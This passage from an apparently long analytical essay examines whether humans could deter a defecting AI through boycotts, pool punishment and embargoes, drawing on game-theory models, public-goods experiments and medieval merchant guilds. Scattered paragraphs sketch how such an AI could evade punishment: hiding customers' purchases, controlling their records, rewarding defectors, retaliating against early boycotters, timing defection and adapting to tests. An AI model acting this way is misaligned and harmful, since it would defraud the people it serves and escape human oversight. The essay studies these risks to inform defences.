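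The second way is what Boyd and Richerson called a moralistic strategy. Its followers cooperate, and they punish anyone who fails to cooperate or fails to punish. If punishment is severe enough, this strategy is stable even in a large group. The same rule covers people who fail to punish a defector and people who fail to punish a non-punisher, so there is no endless series of further free riders. When nearly everyone follows the rule, little punishment is needed.

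The title of Boyd and Richerson's paper says that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". Their moralistic strategy can sustain any costly behavior, whether or not it benefits the group, because people comply only to avoid punishment. It could sustain a boycott of an AI that cheats, but it could equally sustain a boycott of an honest AI or a custom of punishing firms that join boycotts. Because the strategy would stabilize whichever of these norms people had adopted, it can't explain why they would adopt the useful one.

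Competition between groups might favor the useful norm. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) shows that when defectors are rare, members who punish are only slightly worse off than other cooperators, because they seldom have to punish anyone. Weak competition between groups can then be enough to preserve punishment. In a group with no rivals, however, defection is the only stable outcome in the model. Countries and firms compete with one another, but humanity as a whole has no rival group from which to copy a better norm.

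*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* gives a reason to punish that doesn't depend on such competition. Punishment can make a free rider start to contribute, and the punisher then shares in what he produces. Similarly, a customer who cancels an order might find that the AI honors the next one. This private reward weakens the collective threat if the AI can tell its customers apart, because it could deal honestly with the few known to retaliate and keep cheating everyone else.

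### Refusing to help the shirker

Under the moralistic strategy, punishers pay to punish. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) describes a punishment that saves them money. In its model, each of the n members of a group first decides whether to pay C toward a joint project that benefits the others. The members then play a game of mutual aid. In each round, one member chosen at random needs help, and each of the others can give that member b at a smaller cost c. Another round follows with probability w.

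The model compares three types of people. Defectors neither contribute nor help. Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone. Shunners contribute too, but they help only people in good standing. Anyone who doesn't contribute to the project loses good standing for life. A contributor who fails to help someone in good standing loses it until he next helps. Helpers fail by accident with probability e, perhaps because they are ill. Once nearly everyone is a Shunner, Defectors cannot gain a foothold if

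((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > C.

The left-hand side is what a Shunner can expect to gain from mutual aid. With n = 100, w = 0.95, b = 2, c = 1, e = 0.05 and C = 5, it comes to about 18, so contributing is clearly worthwhile. The condition would fail if mutual aid lasted fewer than about five and a half rounds on average, rather than 20.

Shunners also do better than Cooperators, because they save c whenever they refuse to help someone in bad standing. Refusing doesn't lower their payoff or damage their reputation. Accidents strengthen the arrangement, since without them nobody would be in bad standing and Shunners would never save c. In most earlier models, accidents have the opposite effect, because they create offences to punish, and punishing lowers the punisher's payoff.

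The joint project in this model can represent the boycott. Each firm that stops buying from the AI pays C. Firms also lend to one another, share spare parts and help out in emergencies. A firm that keeps buying from the AI would lose that help, and the other firms would save the cost of giving it. The threat of losing help keeps firms in the boycott only if future help from other firms is worth more than the AI's cheap services. If the AI itself offers loans and emergency help, a firm loses less when other firms refuse to help it.

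The model also requires every member to know every other member's history, and Panchanathan and Boyd stress that indirect reciprocity cannot evolve when information is poor. The condition does not depend on the size of the project's benefit, so Shunners can sustain a harmful project as easily as a useful one. Shunners also have trouble getting started in a population that already practises mutual aid but ignores the project. When they refuse to help the others for not contributing, the others regard the refusal as bad conduct, and the Shunners lose most of the help they would have received. Likewise, the first firms to shun the AI's customers might be shunned by everyone else.

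Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that the model leaves out people who accept help but never give it. In his simplified version, cooperation breaks down once such people appear. The original rules offer some protection against them. With the numbers above, someone who contributed to the project but never helped would usually lose good standing in the first round. That person could expect to receive about 2 in help over a lifetime, compared with a Shunner's net gain of about 18. This protection depends on members noticing and remembering each refusal.

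Excluding shirkers from the project's benefits would give people another reason to contribute. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) shows that excluding free riders can overcome second-order free riding, even when exclusion lowers the excluder's own payoff and sometimes fails. The result does not depend on repeated dealings, reputations or competition between groups. But humans cannot exclude anyone from the benefits of deterrence, so they would have to add a benefit to the boycott that they can withhold from shirkers. For example, participants could pool their orders to get a better price from a new supplier and let nobody else use the contract.

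### Acting only when enough others will

A firm that leaves the AI before anyone else may take a loss even though the punishment never reaches the threshold. In the model in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), people avoid this risk by first finding out who else is willing to punish. Group members can give up q of their payoff to signal that they will punish. Everyone then chooses whether to cooperate, and afterward a punisher with threshold τ acts only if at least τ others signaled too. The loss from signaling is large enough that no one gains by signaling and then backing out. In later rounds, people base their behavior on whether the last defection was punished.

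Each punisher also loses less as more people join. With m punishers, each loses k/mᵃ by punishing one target. If a = 2, a lone punisher loses k, while six punishers lose k/36 each, or k/6 in total. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles had small human societies in mind, where a heavily outnumbered offender is unlikely to hurt anyone who confronts him.

The main calculations use groups of 18 unrelated people who interact for an average of 25 rounds. Cooperating lowers a person's payoff by c = 0.01 and produces a total benefit b of either 2c or 4c, which the group shares equally. Sending the signal lowers a person's payoff by 1.5c, as does punishing alone, and being punished lowers the target's payoff by the same amount. 10% of intended acts of cooperation turn into defections. When b is 2c, punishers die out if their threshold is below three, but a stable mixture of punishers and nonpunishers is possible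 at thresholds of three or more. When b is 4c, a stable mixture is possible at every threshold above zero. The average group member does better in these mixed populations than in populations without punishers.

Punishers in this model still do better than nonpunishers only when they are pivotal, which happens in groups with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where punishment would stop if any one of them dropped out. With fewer, signaling leaves them worse off and achieves nothing, and with more, any one of them would do better by leaving the punishing to the rest. If τ is 5, a punisher in a group of 18 can be pivotal up to about 21% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% in the 1,000-human example. The benefit of being pivotal also lasts for many rounds.

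The population reaches the stable mixture only if punishers start above a certain frequency. Below it, they are too rarely pivotal and die out, just as the 1,000 humans drift toward nobody preparing when they start below 0.30. A higher threshold raises both the number of punishers in the stable mixture and the number needed to reach it. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles find that punishers can spread from very small numbers if group members are as closely related as genetic data suggest hunter-gatherers were. Firms deciding whether to boycott an AI have no equivalent of kinship, but a few large customers who agree to sign first might get a boycott started.

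A public pledge could provide the model's signal in the boycott. Each firm would promise to leave the AI if at least 333 others made the same promise, and would post a bond that it would lose if it broke its word. If the organizers could also close the list at 334 names, every signatory would know that its own withdrawal would end the boycott. The pledge would protect willing firms from wasted effort, but it wouldn't make other firms willing to join, because each would still prefer to let others sign.

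The total cost of punishing an AI may not fall as more people join in. With a = 1, it stays the same however many take part, and punishers have to be much more common before punishment is stable. The three-hundredth firm to leave an AI has to find a replacement just like the first, and may even pay more if good suppliers are scarce. Having many punishers helps if the AI retaliates but can't retaliate against everyone at once. It also helps if the punishers can seize the AI's money and share it. Joining might then be profitable, and people would only need to agree on when to act. However, an AI with a large bank balance would have reason to fear that humans would seize its money whether or not it had defected.

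### Paying before anything goes wrong

Pool punishment, such as that carried out by courts, differs from peer punishment, where each person decides after an offence whether to punish and pays for it then. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two in a model where people copy those who earn more.

When nobody defects, peer punishment costs less than pool punishment because there is nobody to punish. But it also gives people no way to tell who would punish a defector and who wouldn't. Members of a punishment pool must pay a fee every round, so the others can identify anyone who doesn't pay, even when nobody has defected, and punish him before his refusal does any damage.

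Pool punishers therefore do better than peer punishers when the group also punishes second-order free riders. Otherwise, peer punishers do better, because pool punishers keep paying for an institution that others use for free. Sigmund and colleagues describe pool punishment as trading efficiency for stability, because members give up some income each year to pay for an institution that may not be needed. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* reports that laboratory players also moved toward pool punishment once they could punish those who didn't support it.

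An institution may need to punish its own non-payers before it punishes anyone else. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains why with a group of four. Each member has one token and can either keep it or give it to a fund that penalizes those who keep theirs. Suppose each token in the fund removes two from the non-payers, who share the loss equally. If the other three pay, a member who refuses keeps one token but loses six. If only two others pay, refusing still leaves him one token worse off than paying. If only one other pays, refusing leaves him a third of a token better off. Paying is therefore in a member's own interest when at least two others pay. A fund that spent everything on ordinary offenders and ignored non-payers would gradually run out of money.

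An international body that could disable a rogue AI might work the same way. Its members would pay a yearly fee, and it would first use its powers against members that fell behind on payments. Non-payment would be visible years before any AI defected. The body would still need enough paying members at the start to deter others from refusing to pay, so the threshold problem would remain on a smaller scale.

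In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, neither kind of punishment emerges unless people can opt out of the joint project. When defectors have taken over, people who opt out and live on a modest safe income do better than the defectors. As participation shrinks, small cooperative groups become profitable again and punishers can establish themselves. Humans may have no comparable way to opt out of a world in which powerful AI systems operate, so they would probably have to set up the institution deliberately rather than count on it to emerge by imitation.

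### Agents that can read each other's strategies

All the arrangements so far use people's past conduct to identify those who fail to punish. If agents could read one another's plans, they could identify those who would fail to punish before the first round. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tests this with a tournament in which every strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, called the dictator, reads the other's document and then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Each pair also plays with the roles reversed. A large language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

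Payoffs rise with the logarithm of the money, so each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. With a sum of 60, a dictator gains 0.68 by keeping everything instead of half, while receiving half is worth 3.43 to the other player. A player therefore still gains from sharing with five others if this persuades one more player to share with him.

Most of the nine strategies share with cooperators and take from a player who always takes. This deters selfishness but does not keep people vigilant. If no selfish player is present, someone who shares with everybody earns as much as someone who shares selectively. Players who share with everybody are the second-order free riders here, and they can then spread and make selfishness profitable again.

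One strategy in the tournament, called the cooperation coalition, also takes from players who share with exploiters. Glass proves that a single such strategy is enough to put a player who shares with everyone at a disadvantage. If the pool also contains conditional cooperators who share with one another, the coalition and the generous player, and the coalition shares with them, the generous player earns less than any conditional cooperator by at least the value of one share. This holds even when nobody in the pool is selfish, because the coalition reacts to what the generous player would do according to his document.

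A rival strategy, called chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. It therefore protects the generous player and punishes the coalition for taking from him. The coalition in turn punishes chivalry for sharing with him, although both strategies oppose exploitation. When Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting populations, about 80% ended with the coalition's norm and about 20% with chivalry's. Total welfare was almost the same under both. States facing an AI defector could divide in a similar way. One alliance might sanction every country that still traded with the AI, while another defended poor countries that could not afford to stop, and the two could use much of their strength against each other.

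The tournament differs greatly from a global boycott. Its players meet in pairs and only once, and the nine documents total about five hundred words. The result also comes from a single-author preprint. Two other language models made the same decisions in about 96% and 98% of pairings, so the outcome doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. It depends much more on the documents being honest, which the game guarantees because a player's document determines what he does. A real company can publish a policy of boycotting AI defectors while a subsidiary buys from one through a reseller. Glass acknowledges that outside the game people would have to investigate, and that an AI under investigation might adapt its behavior to the tests.

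### An outsider as the target

Joint punishment is possible despite second-order free riding, but it depends on seeing who failed to punish, whether from a label, a known history or an unpaid fee. The model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles needs less information, because its punishers only have to know how many others are willing to punish. However, free riders remain in the group, and for punishers to tolerate them, punishment must depend often enough on each punisher taking part.

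In most of these models, group members punish one another, whereas an AI defector is an outsider. A punished member may go back to contributing, and he depends on the group for help, trade or protection. An AI may depend on humans much less, so the models describe how humans could discipline a firm that stays out of the boycott better than they describe the boycott itself. In the models' terms, joining the boycott is the contribution, and a firm that keeps trading with the AI is the group member punished for not contributing.

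An outsider such as an AI can also interfere with the information that the solutions rely on. If a firm secretly keeps buying from the AI, the AI can help hide the purchases, and if it does the firm's bookkeeping, it controls the records that an inspector would ask for. The AI may also reward people for staying out of the boycott, which a lone free rider in these models cannot do.

Finally, a free rider inside a group gains a fixed amount, the contribution he withholds, while an AI can choose when to defect and how much to take. In the 1,000-human example, the threshold m* rises by one for every 9 the AI adds to its gain. If the AI waits until defection is worth more than 9,000, m* exceeds 1,000, and the AI will defect even if every human is certain to punish it.

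## Experiments on who pays to punish

In laboratory experiments, people often pay to punish strangers even when they can expect nothing in return. The usual test is a public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to put into a joint project, whose proceeds all members share equally whether or not they contributed. In some versions, members can then give up part of their earnings to reduce another member's.

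The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi ran an early experiment on pool punishment in 1986. *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam, 2014) notes that his subjects, in groups of four, could choose to fund a sanctioning institution. The fund penalized the member who gave least to the project. Members who trusted other people least paid more into the fund than those who trusted them most. Distrust of their partners can therefore make people more willing to pay for enforcement, even though it makes them reluctant to contribute to the project itself.

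### Punishing strangers

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let individuals punish one another directly. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Each token put into a shared project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but 0.4 to the person who gave it. If all four gave everything, each earned 32. If one gave nothing and the other three gave everything, the free rider earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

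Each group played ten rounds in which members could only contribute and ten in which they could also punish. In the rounds with punishment, members saw each other's contributions and could assign anyone up to ten punishment points. Each point reduced the target's earnings from that round by 10%. Two points cost the punisher 2 tokens, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

At these prices, punishment was cheaper when several people shared it. In the example above, three points would make free riding unprofitable by cutting the free rider's earnings from 44 to about 31. One person assigning all three points would pay 4 tokens, while three people assigning one point each would pay 3 tokens in total.

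Even at that price, a player who cares only about money should never punish. In the last round, punishing costs money and can't influence anyone's later behavior. If all players are selfish and know it, nobody fears punishment in that round and nobody contributes. Punishing in the ninth round is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the option to punish should make no difference.

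It made a large difference, both when the same four people stayed together and when a computer drew new groups every round. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

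In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players gave everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same players gave nothing in the last round without it. Contributions also jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment, before anybody had used it, so at least some potential free riders expected the others to punish free riding.

The punishers mostly targeted people who gave less than the others. In the stable groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points from them, which cut that person's earnings for the round by about two thirds. People who gave more than average received far fewer points. After being punished, low contributors in these groups gave more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

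Players punished even when they could not meet the same person again, which suggests that they were not just trying to get better partners for later rounds. Random regrouping had left a very small chance of a second meeting, so Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions that ruled it out. Contributions in those sessions did not differ significantly from those in the randomly drawn groups, and punishment followed a similar pattern. They obtained the same result in a larger experiment in 2002. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes another check, in which players received feedback only after the last round and so could not teach each other anything during the game. The amount of punishment did not change significantly.

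Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 francs when everyone else had given between 14 and 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average anger was 5.7, compared with 3.8 when the others had given between 3 and 7. When asked to imagine being the free rider, people expected slightly more anger than the others reported. Angry people will carry out a threat that a calculating person would drop, and a target who expects the anger is deterred before any punishment happens.

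*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* first measured how inclined each participant was to cooperate, then had them play a single public goods game in groups of four. People inclined to give nothing punished about as much as people inclined to cooperate, so some free riders are not second-order free riders. If this holds outside the laboratory, a firm's refusal to pay for AI oversight before a defection is weak evidence of whether it would join a boycott afterwards.

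In the first round, however, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. The stable groups earned more from the fourth round on, and the reshuffled ones only from the ninth. Members had to carry out the threat to make it credible, and their groups benefited later, when few people needed punishing. Humans who face an AI that can do serious damage with a single defection may not get several rounds to prove that they are willing to punish.

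### When the target hits back

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players never learned who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to take revenge on. In 2008, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis removed this protection in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* by adding a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them.

People retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. This made cooperators less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. Groups with both punishment and counter-punishment earned less than groups that could not punish, in which most people were free riding.

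Nikiforakis's game is the closest laboratory game to a human crowd facing an AI that can respond, but it probably understates the danger of retaliation. Its targets had the same power to hurt as their punishers, and they retaliated only some of the time. An AI that handles a firm's freight, money and records could do far more harm to the firm than the firm does by cancelling the AI's contract. It could also retaliate predictably against the first few firms to leave, to deter the rest from leaving.

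Punishment does not clearly raise group earnings, even over many rounds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that it often lowers them in short experiments, but that earnings rise as cooperation improves and punishment becomes rarer. One fifty-round experiment with fixed groups did find that punishment raised earnings, but it limited the ways players could punish. When Engelmann and Nikiforakis let players avenge punishment over a long series of rounds, punishment no longer raised earnings.

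Some people also punish those who contribute most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. The researchers called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

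Students in all 16 cities punished free riders about equally, but antisocial punishment varied widely. In Boston, where it was rarest, the average contribution was 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18.0 with it. In Muscat, where it was most common, the average was 10.0 without punishment and 9.9 with it, and in Athens it was 6.4 without and 5.7 with. In five of the cities, the option to punish did not significantly change cooperation. Nearly all earlier experiments had taken place in the United States and Western Europe, where the option to punish always increased cooperation.

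The damage from antisocial punishment appears within cities as well as between them. When Herrmann and colleagues compared groups from the same city, they found that contributions were about 1.3 tokens lower for each extra point in a group's average antisocial punishment, and about 0.5 tokens higher for each extra point in its average punishment of free riders. A point of misdirected punishment thus seems to do more harm than a point of well-aimed punishment does good, at least within the same small group.

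Revenge explains part of this behavior. When all the cities were analyzed together, players were more likely to punish cooperators if they had been punished in the previous round, and the effect was highly significant in seven individual cities. Players did not know who had punished them, but cooperators were the most likely suspects. Other players may have wanted to earn more than everyone else, or may have resented people whose generosity made them look bad.

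Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are correlations among 16 groups of students, so they can't show that courts restrain revenge. But in these data, private punishment worked best where public enforcement was already good, which casts doubt on the hope that informal punishment will make up for failing institutions. An AI defector with customers in all 16 cities would probably face punishers who work together in some cities and fight one another in others.

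### Punishing the people who do not punish

Boyd and Richerson's moralistic strategy, under which people punish both defectors and anyone who fails to punish, can keep a large group cooperating. In 2008, Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay tested whether people behave this way. In three experiments, participants played a cooperative game and could then reward or punish others for their earlier use of rewards and punishments.

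People rewarded players who had rewarded cooperators and punished players who had not. But they did not reward players who had punished free riders or punish those who had not, and they did not think better of the punishers.

This is a problem for a boycott that relies on firms shunning those that keep using the AI. People seem to get angry readily at the original offender, but not at a bystander. Organizers might do better to reward firms for leaving the AI, for instance with preferential orders from other members, than to penalize those that remain. But rewards become expensive when they work, because the organizers have to pay everyone who joins, whereas a penalty that deters everyone costs almost nothing to apply.

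People do accept such penalties when an institution imposes them. In Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski's 2012 experiment, players moved toward pool punishment once those who didn't support it could also be punished. Zhang, Li and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (2013), in which players could pay into a punishment pool beforehand or punish individually afterwards. Pool punishment emerged only if the pool also punished people who had not paid into it. Peer punishment was more durable than Zhang and colleagues had expected from the theory.

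The two findings are easier to reconcile given who makes the decision. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants had to single out a bystander and spend their own money to punish him. Members of a pool agree to a rule that then applies to everyone, including people they have no particular grudge against. An AI-monitoring agency that automatically fines members for late payment would not depend on any member being angry with another.

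People also have to be willing to live under such an institution. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in 2006 by letting players choose, in each of thirty rounds, between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could not. At first, only about a third chose the group with sanctions. Its members contributed more and eventually earned more, and by the end nearly all the players had joined it and were contributing almost everything they could.

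This suggests that people's initial dislike of sanctions can be overcome, but the players had a reason to move that countries may lack. Each group kept the proceeds of its own project, so players in the group without sanctions could see the others getting richer and could share in the gains only by joining them. Deterring AI systems would also benefit countries that stay out of the agency policing them, so those countries would not have the same incentive to join.

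### Punishing a machine

If anger makes threats credible, it matters whether people get as angry at machines as at each other. One test uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who rejects a small offer gives up money to punish the proposer.

In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they received offers to split $10. Participants rejected offers of $1 or $2 significantly more often when they believed a person, rather than a computer, had made them. The anterior insula, a brain region associated with disgust and other negative emotions, also responded more strongly to unfair offers from people than from computers.

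These results may mean that people are less offended by a machine, or that they see no point in punishing a computer that has no use for money. The second reason for leniency would not apply to an AI that owns property and plainly tries to keep it. It also would not apply to an AI whose fraud enriches a company, because customers could direct their anger at the company's managers.

People are also more willing to exploit machines than other people. In a 2021 study by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, participants played each game only once and without communication. They expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human partner, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

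In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them paired with the language model GPT-5.2. Each player received 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 37 and the other received nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Every participant played seven games, each with a new partner, and knew whether that partner was an AI.

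With that probability of continuing, the threat never to cooperate again is strong enough to sustain cooperation, since it works at any value above 35%. Whether people did cooperate depended mainly on conversation:

| Partner and communication | Participants | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| AI, chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
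| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

The gap of about 8 percentage points between AI and human partners was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Once people could talk to the AI, they treated it no worse than they treated a person. But the experiment had no treatment in which two humans played without chat, so it can't show how much of the low cooperation in the first row was due to the partner being a machine.

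The AI hardly ever defected first. Without chat, it opened almost every game by cooperating, while people did so in only 50% to 65%. When cooperation broke down in that treatment, the human had defected first 99.6% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of these participants followed a strategy of always defecting.

This behavior poses a different problem for deterrence than reluctance to punish does. Good conduct often failed to protect the AI, as in Salib and Goldstein's state of nature. A single conversation before the game removed most of the problem, which suggests that people were more unsure of what the AI would do than hostile to it.

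There is less evidence on how people respond when the AI defects. People retaliated in about a third to three quarters of cases, depending on the treatment, and for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. GPT-5.2 retaliated much more. Without chat, it punished nearly every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the game ended. When people could talk before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) toward another human and unconditional cooperation toward the AI. That estimate is uncertain because only about one round in six came after a defection, and until somebody defects, a person who would never punish behaves the same as one who would.

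The paper also concludes that people keep their promises but carry out their threats only half the time. The figure for threats is based on 108 threats made by people and the AI in the treatment with chat before every round. People made a threat in only 1.6% of their 849 contributions to those chats, or about 14 times, so GPT-5.2 must have made most of the 108. The result is therefore very little evidence of whether humans bluff.

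Retaliation in this game also requires much less sacrifice than a boycott. A player who expects the AI to defect gets 17 points by defecting too and nothing by cooperating, so defecting both punishes the AI and earns the player more. Each participant also faced an AI alone, as in the experiments of Sanfey and Karpus, so they couldn't leave the punishing to somebody else and didn't have to wonder how many others would join in.

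### From four players to millions

In 2007, the economist Jeffrey Carpenter compared groups of five with groups of ten and found that the larger groups contributed just as much, because their members punished about as readily. Contributions fell when he restricted which other members each person could observe. Group size may therefore matter less than what members can see, at least in groups of up to ten.

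In much larger groups, punishing alone takes far more tokens relative to the punisher's own loss. With the payoffs that Herrmann and colleagues used, a free rider who keeps 20 tokens in a group of four costs each of the others 8 and gains 12. Each token spent on punishment removes three, so a single punisher can cancel that gain for 4 tokens, half of what he has just lost. In a group of 1,000, with each contributed token still returning 1.6 tokens in total, the same free rider costs each of the others about 0.03 tokens. Cancelling his gain takes nearly 7 tokens, which is trivial if everyone shares it but more than 200 times a single member's loss, so anyone who paid it alone would have to be angry on behalf of the whole group.

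If an AI robbed a few hundred customers outright, some of the victims would be angry enough to pay to punish it. People who weren't robbed would be reacting to a harm done to strangers, which most of them would consider modest.

The price of punishment also affects cooperation. In 2008, Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann varied whether each token spent on punishment removed one, two, three or four tokens from the target. Contributions rose steadily with the number removed. When punishment was weak, cooperation declined over time, as it does without punishment, and groups were worse off than if they had been unable to punish.

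A boycott could easily fall at the weak end of this range. Suppose a customer pays an AI 100 a year, of which 5 is profit, and the next cheapest supplier charges 110. Switching costs the customer 10 a year and the AI 5, so the AI loses only half as much as the customer. A data-centre operator that cuts off a tenant's computing power, however, may lose a month's rent and stop the tenant's entire business. On this evidence, people would be much more likely to sustain a cutoff like this than such a boycott.

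Small stakes also limit what the experiments can show. Fehr and Gächter's participants earned an average of $34 in two hours, and punishing someone usually cost them cents. Many people who would give up a dollar to punish a stranger would not give up the supplier that keeps their business solvent. The free riders had no way to hide what they had contributed, pay others to ignore it, or wait until the group was weak, all of which a capable AI might do.

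The experiments do establish that some people will punish even when they are not pivotal, and even a minority of such people would make it much easier to recruit the others needed to deter the AI. If 300 of the 1,000 humans in the earlier example prepare for a boycott on principle, whatever the others do, only 34 of the remaining 700 have to join them to reach the 334 needed. Each of those 700 can then be pivotal up to about 7% of the time, so peace has to be worth only about 14 times the cost of preparing, rather than 37 times.

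## Trade embargoes by merchant guilds and by states

Medieval merchants risked much more by punishing someone than laboratory players do. A merchant who joined an embargo gave up a season's trade or more, and the target was a ruler with soldiers. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a repeated game to explain how merchants could still discipline rulers. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif, 2006) presents the model again with more of the history.

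A ruler earned taxes from foreign merchants every year, but he could also seize their goods or let his subjects do it. In Boston, England, in about 1241, a dispute over a loan ended with English merchants beating and robbing the Flemings in the town. King Edward I complained in 1283 that many merchants stayed away from England because they did not feel safe there. The victims could seldom fight back, since castles were hard to take and the ports were far from home, so their main recourse was to stop coming.

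### Why one victim's boycott is too weak

In the model, x merchants visit a city each year and their trade is worth f(x), which rises until x reaches the efficient level, x*, and then falls. The ruler takes a share τ of the trade in tax and spends a share c on protecting it, so he earns (τ − c)f(x) a year. If he leaves a fraction ε of the merchants unprotected, he saves εcf(x) that year. The saving can also stand for goods he seizes.

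Suppose, as an invented example, that x merchants trade f(x) = 200x − x²/10 silver marks a year. The efficient level is then 1,000 merchants, who trade 100,000 marks a year. If the tax is 10% of this trade and protection costs 5%, the ruler spends 5 marks a year on protecting each merchant and keeps 5,000 marks.

A ruler who cheats one merchant saves 5 marks. The victim never returns, but total trade falls by only 0.1 marks a year, because at the efficient level of trade, the last merchant adds almost nothing. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the ruler's loss has a present value of less than 0.05 marks, about a hundredth of what he saved.

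The same threat would have worked when the city was smaller. With 100 merchants, losing one would reduce trade by about 180 marks a year and cost the ruler about 81 marks in present value, while cheating that merchant would save the ruler less than 10. The growth of trade therefore removes the protection each merchant had when there were few. An AI may likewise need every customer when it has a hundred, but not when it has ten million.

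### Why word of mouth isn't enough

A victim could warn his friends, but if only he and nine others stay away, the ruler loses about 4.5 marks in present value, less than the 5 he saved. Eleven absent merchants would deter him, but it would take 34 if the city had 10,000 merchants who each traded as much on average. A circle of friends that doesn't grow with the market eventually becomes too small to deter him. Greif and his coauthors prove a general version in which each merchant is a negligible part of the trade. If the number of people who hear of an abuse is at most a fixed multiple of the number of victims, they cannot deter the ruler at the efficient level of trade, however large that multiple is.

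These losses grow faster than the number of merchants who leave, whereas in the earlier example of 1,000 humans, each punisher added the same amount to the AI's losses. If ten times as many merchants stay away, the ruler loses a hundred times as much. An embargo therefore does the ruler very little harm at first and becomes dangerous only when many merchants have joined.

Informal embargoes sometimes succeeded. In about 1050, the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, a 10% tariff, though Islamic law set it at 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and within a year he had dropped the extra charge. But he had wronged the whole group at once, so every member had a grievance. When a ruler cheated only a few people, merchants elsewhere might hear about it late or disagree about whether he had broken his agreement.

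A guild could settle such questions by investigating and announcing an embargo. If all 1,000 merchants then stay away for good, the ruler loses 5,000 marks a year, with a present value of 45,000. Even cheating everyone would save him only 5,000. The guild doesn't have to discover every abuse either. If the chance of an embargo is only as large as the share of merchants cheated, cheating one merchant carries a one in a thousand risk of losing 45,000 marks. That is an expected loss of 45 marks for a gain of 5. In general, the threat works if

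c ≤ δ(τ − c)/(1 − δ).

The condition depends on what the ruler earns from an average merchant, not on what he earns from the last one to arrive.

### The rising reward for breaking an embargo

Announcing an embargo does not by itself give merchants a reason to stay away. In the simplest equilibrium of the model, merchants respect the embargo because they expect the ruler to rob anyone who comes, and he robs them because he expects no one to return however he treats them. Greif calls this implausible, since a ruler who has lost his trade has good reason to welcome the few merchants who still come.

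His welcome can also be credible. As trade shrinks, each remaining merchant is worth more to the ruler, so the merchant's own threat to leave becomes strong enough to protect him. The ruler can afford to offer lower taxes too. In the example, the offers would look like this:

| Merchants still trading | Trade per merchant (marks) | Lowest tax at which the ruler would keep his word | What each merchant keeps after that tax (marks) |
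|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 110 | 8.1% | 101 |
| 500 | 150 | 5.8% | 141 |
| 100 | 190 | 5.6% | 179 |

Before the embargo, each merchant kept 90 marks after tax. A merchant who trades during the embargo, when only 99 others do, can keep almost twice as much before expenses. An embargo therefore becomes more tempting to break as it becomes more effective, even if nobody's opinion of the ruler has changed.

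The ruler in this example could credibly protect up to 941 merchants without any guild. Their trade is worth 99,652 marks, so if they all kept trading with him during an embargo, he would lose about 0.35% of his income. The present value of the threat would fall from 45,000 marks to about 157. He could then cheat 50 merchants, save 250 marks, and come out ahead even if the guild always found out.

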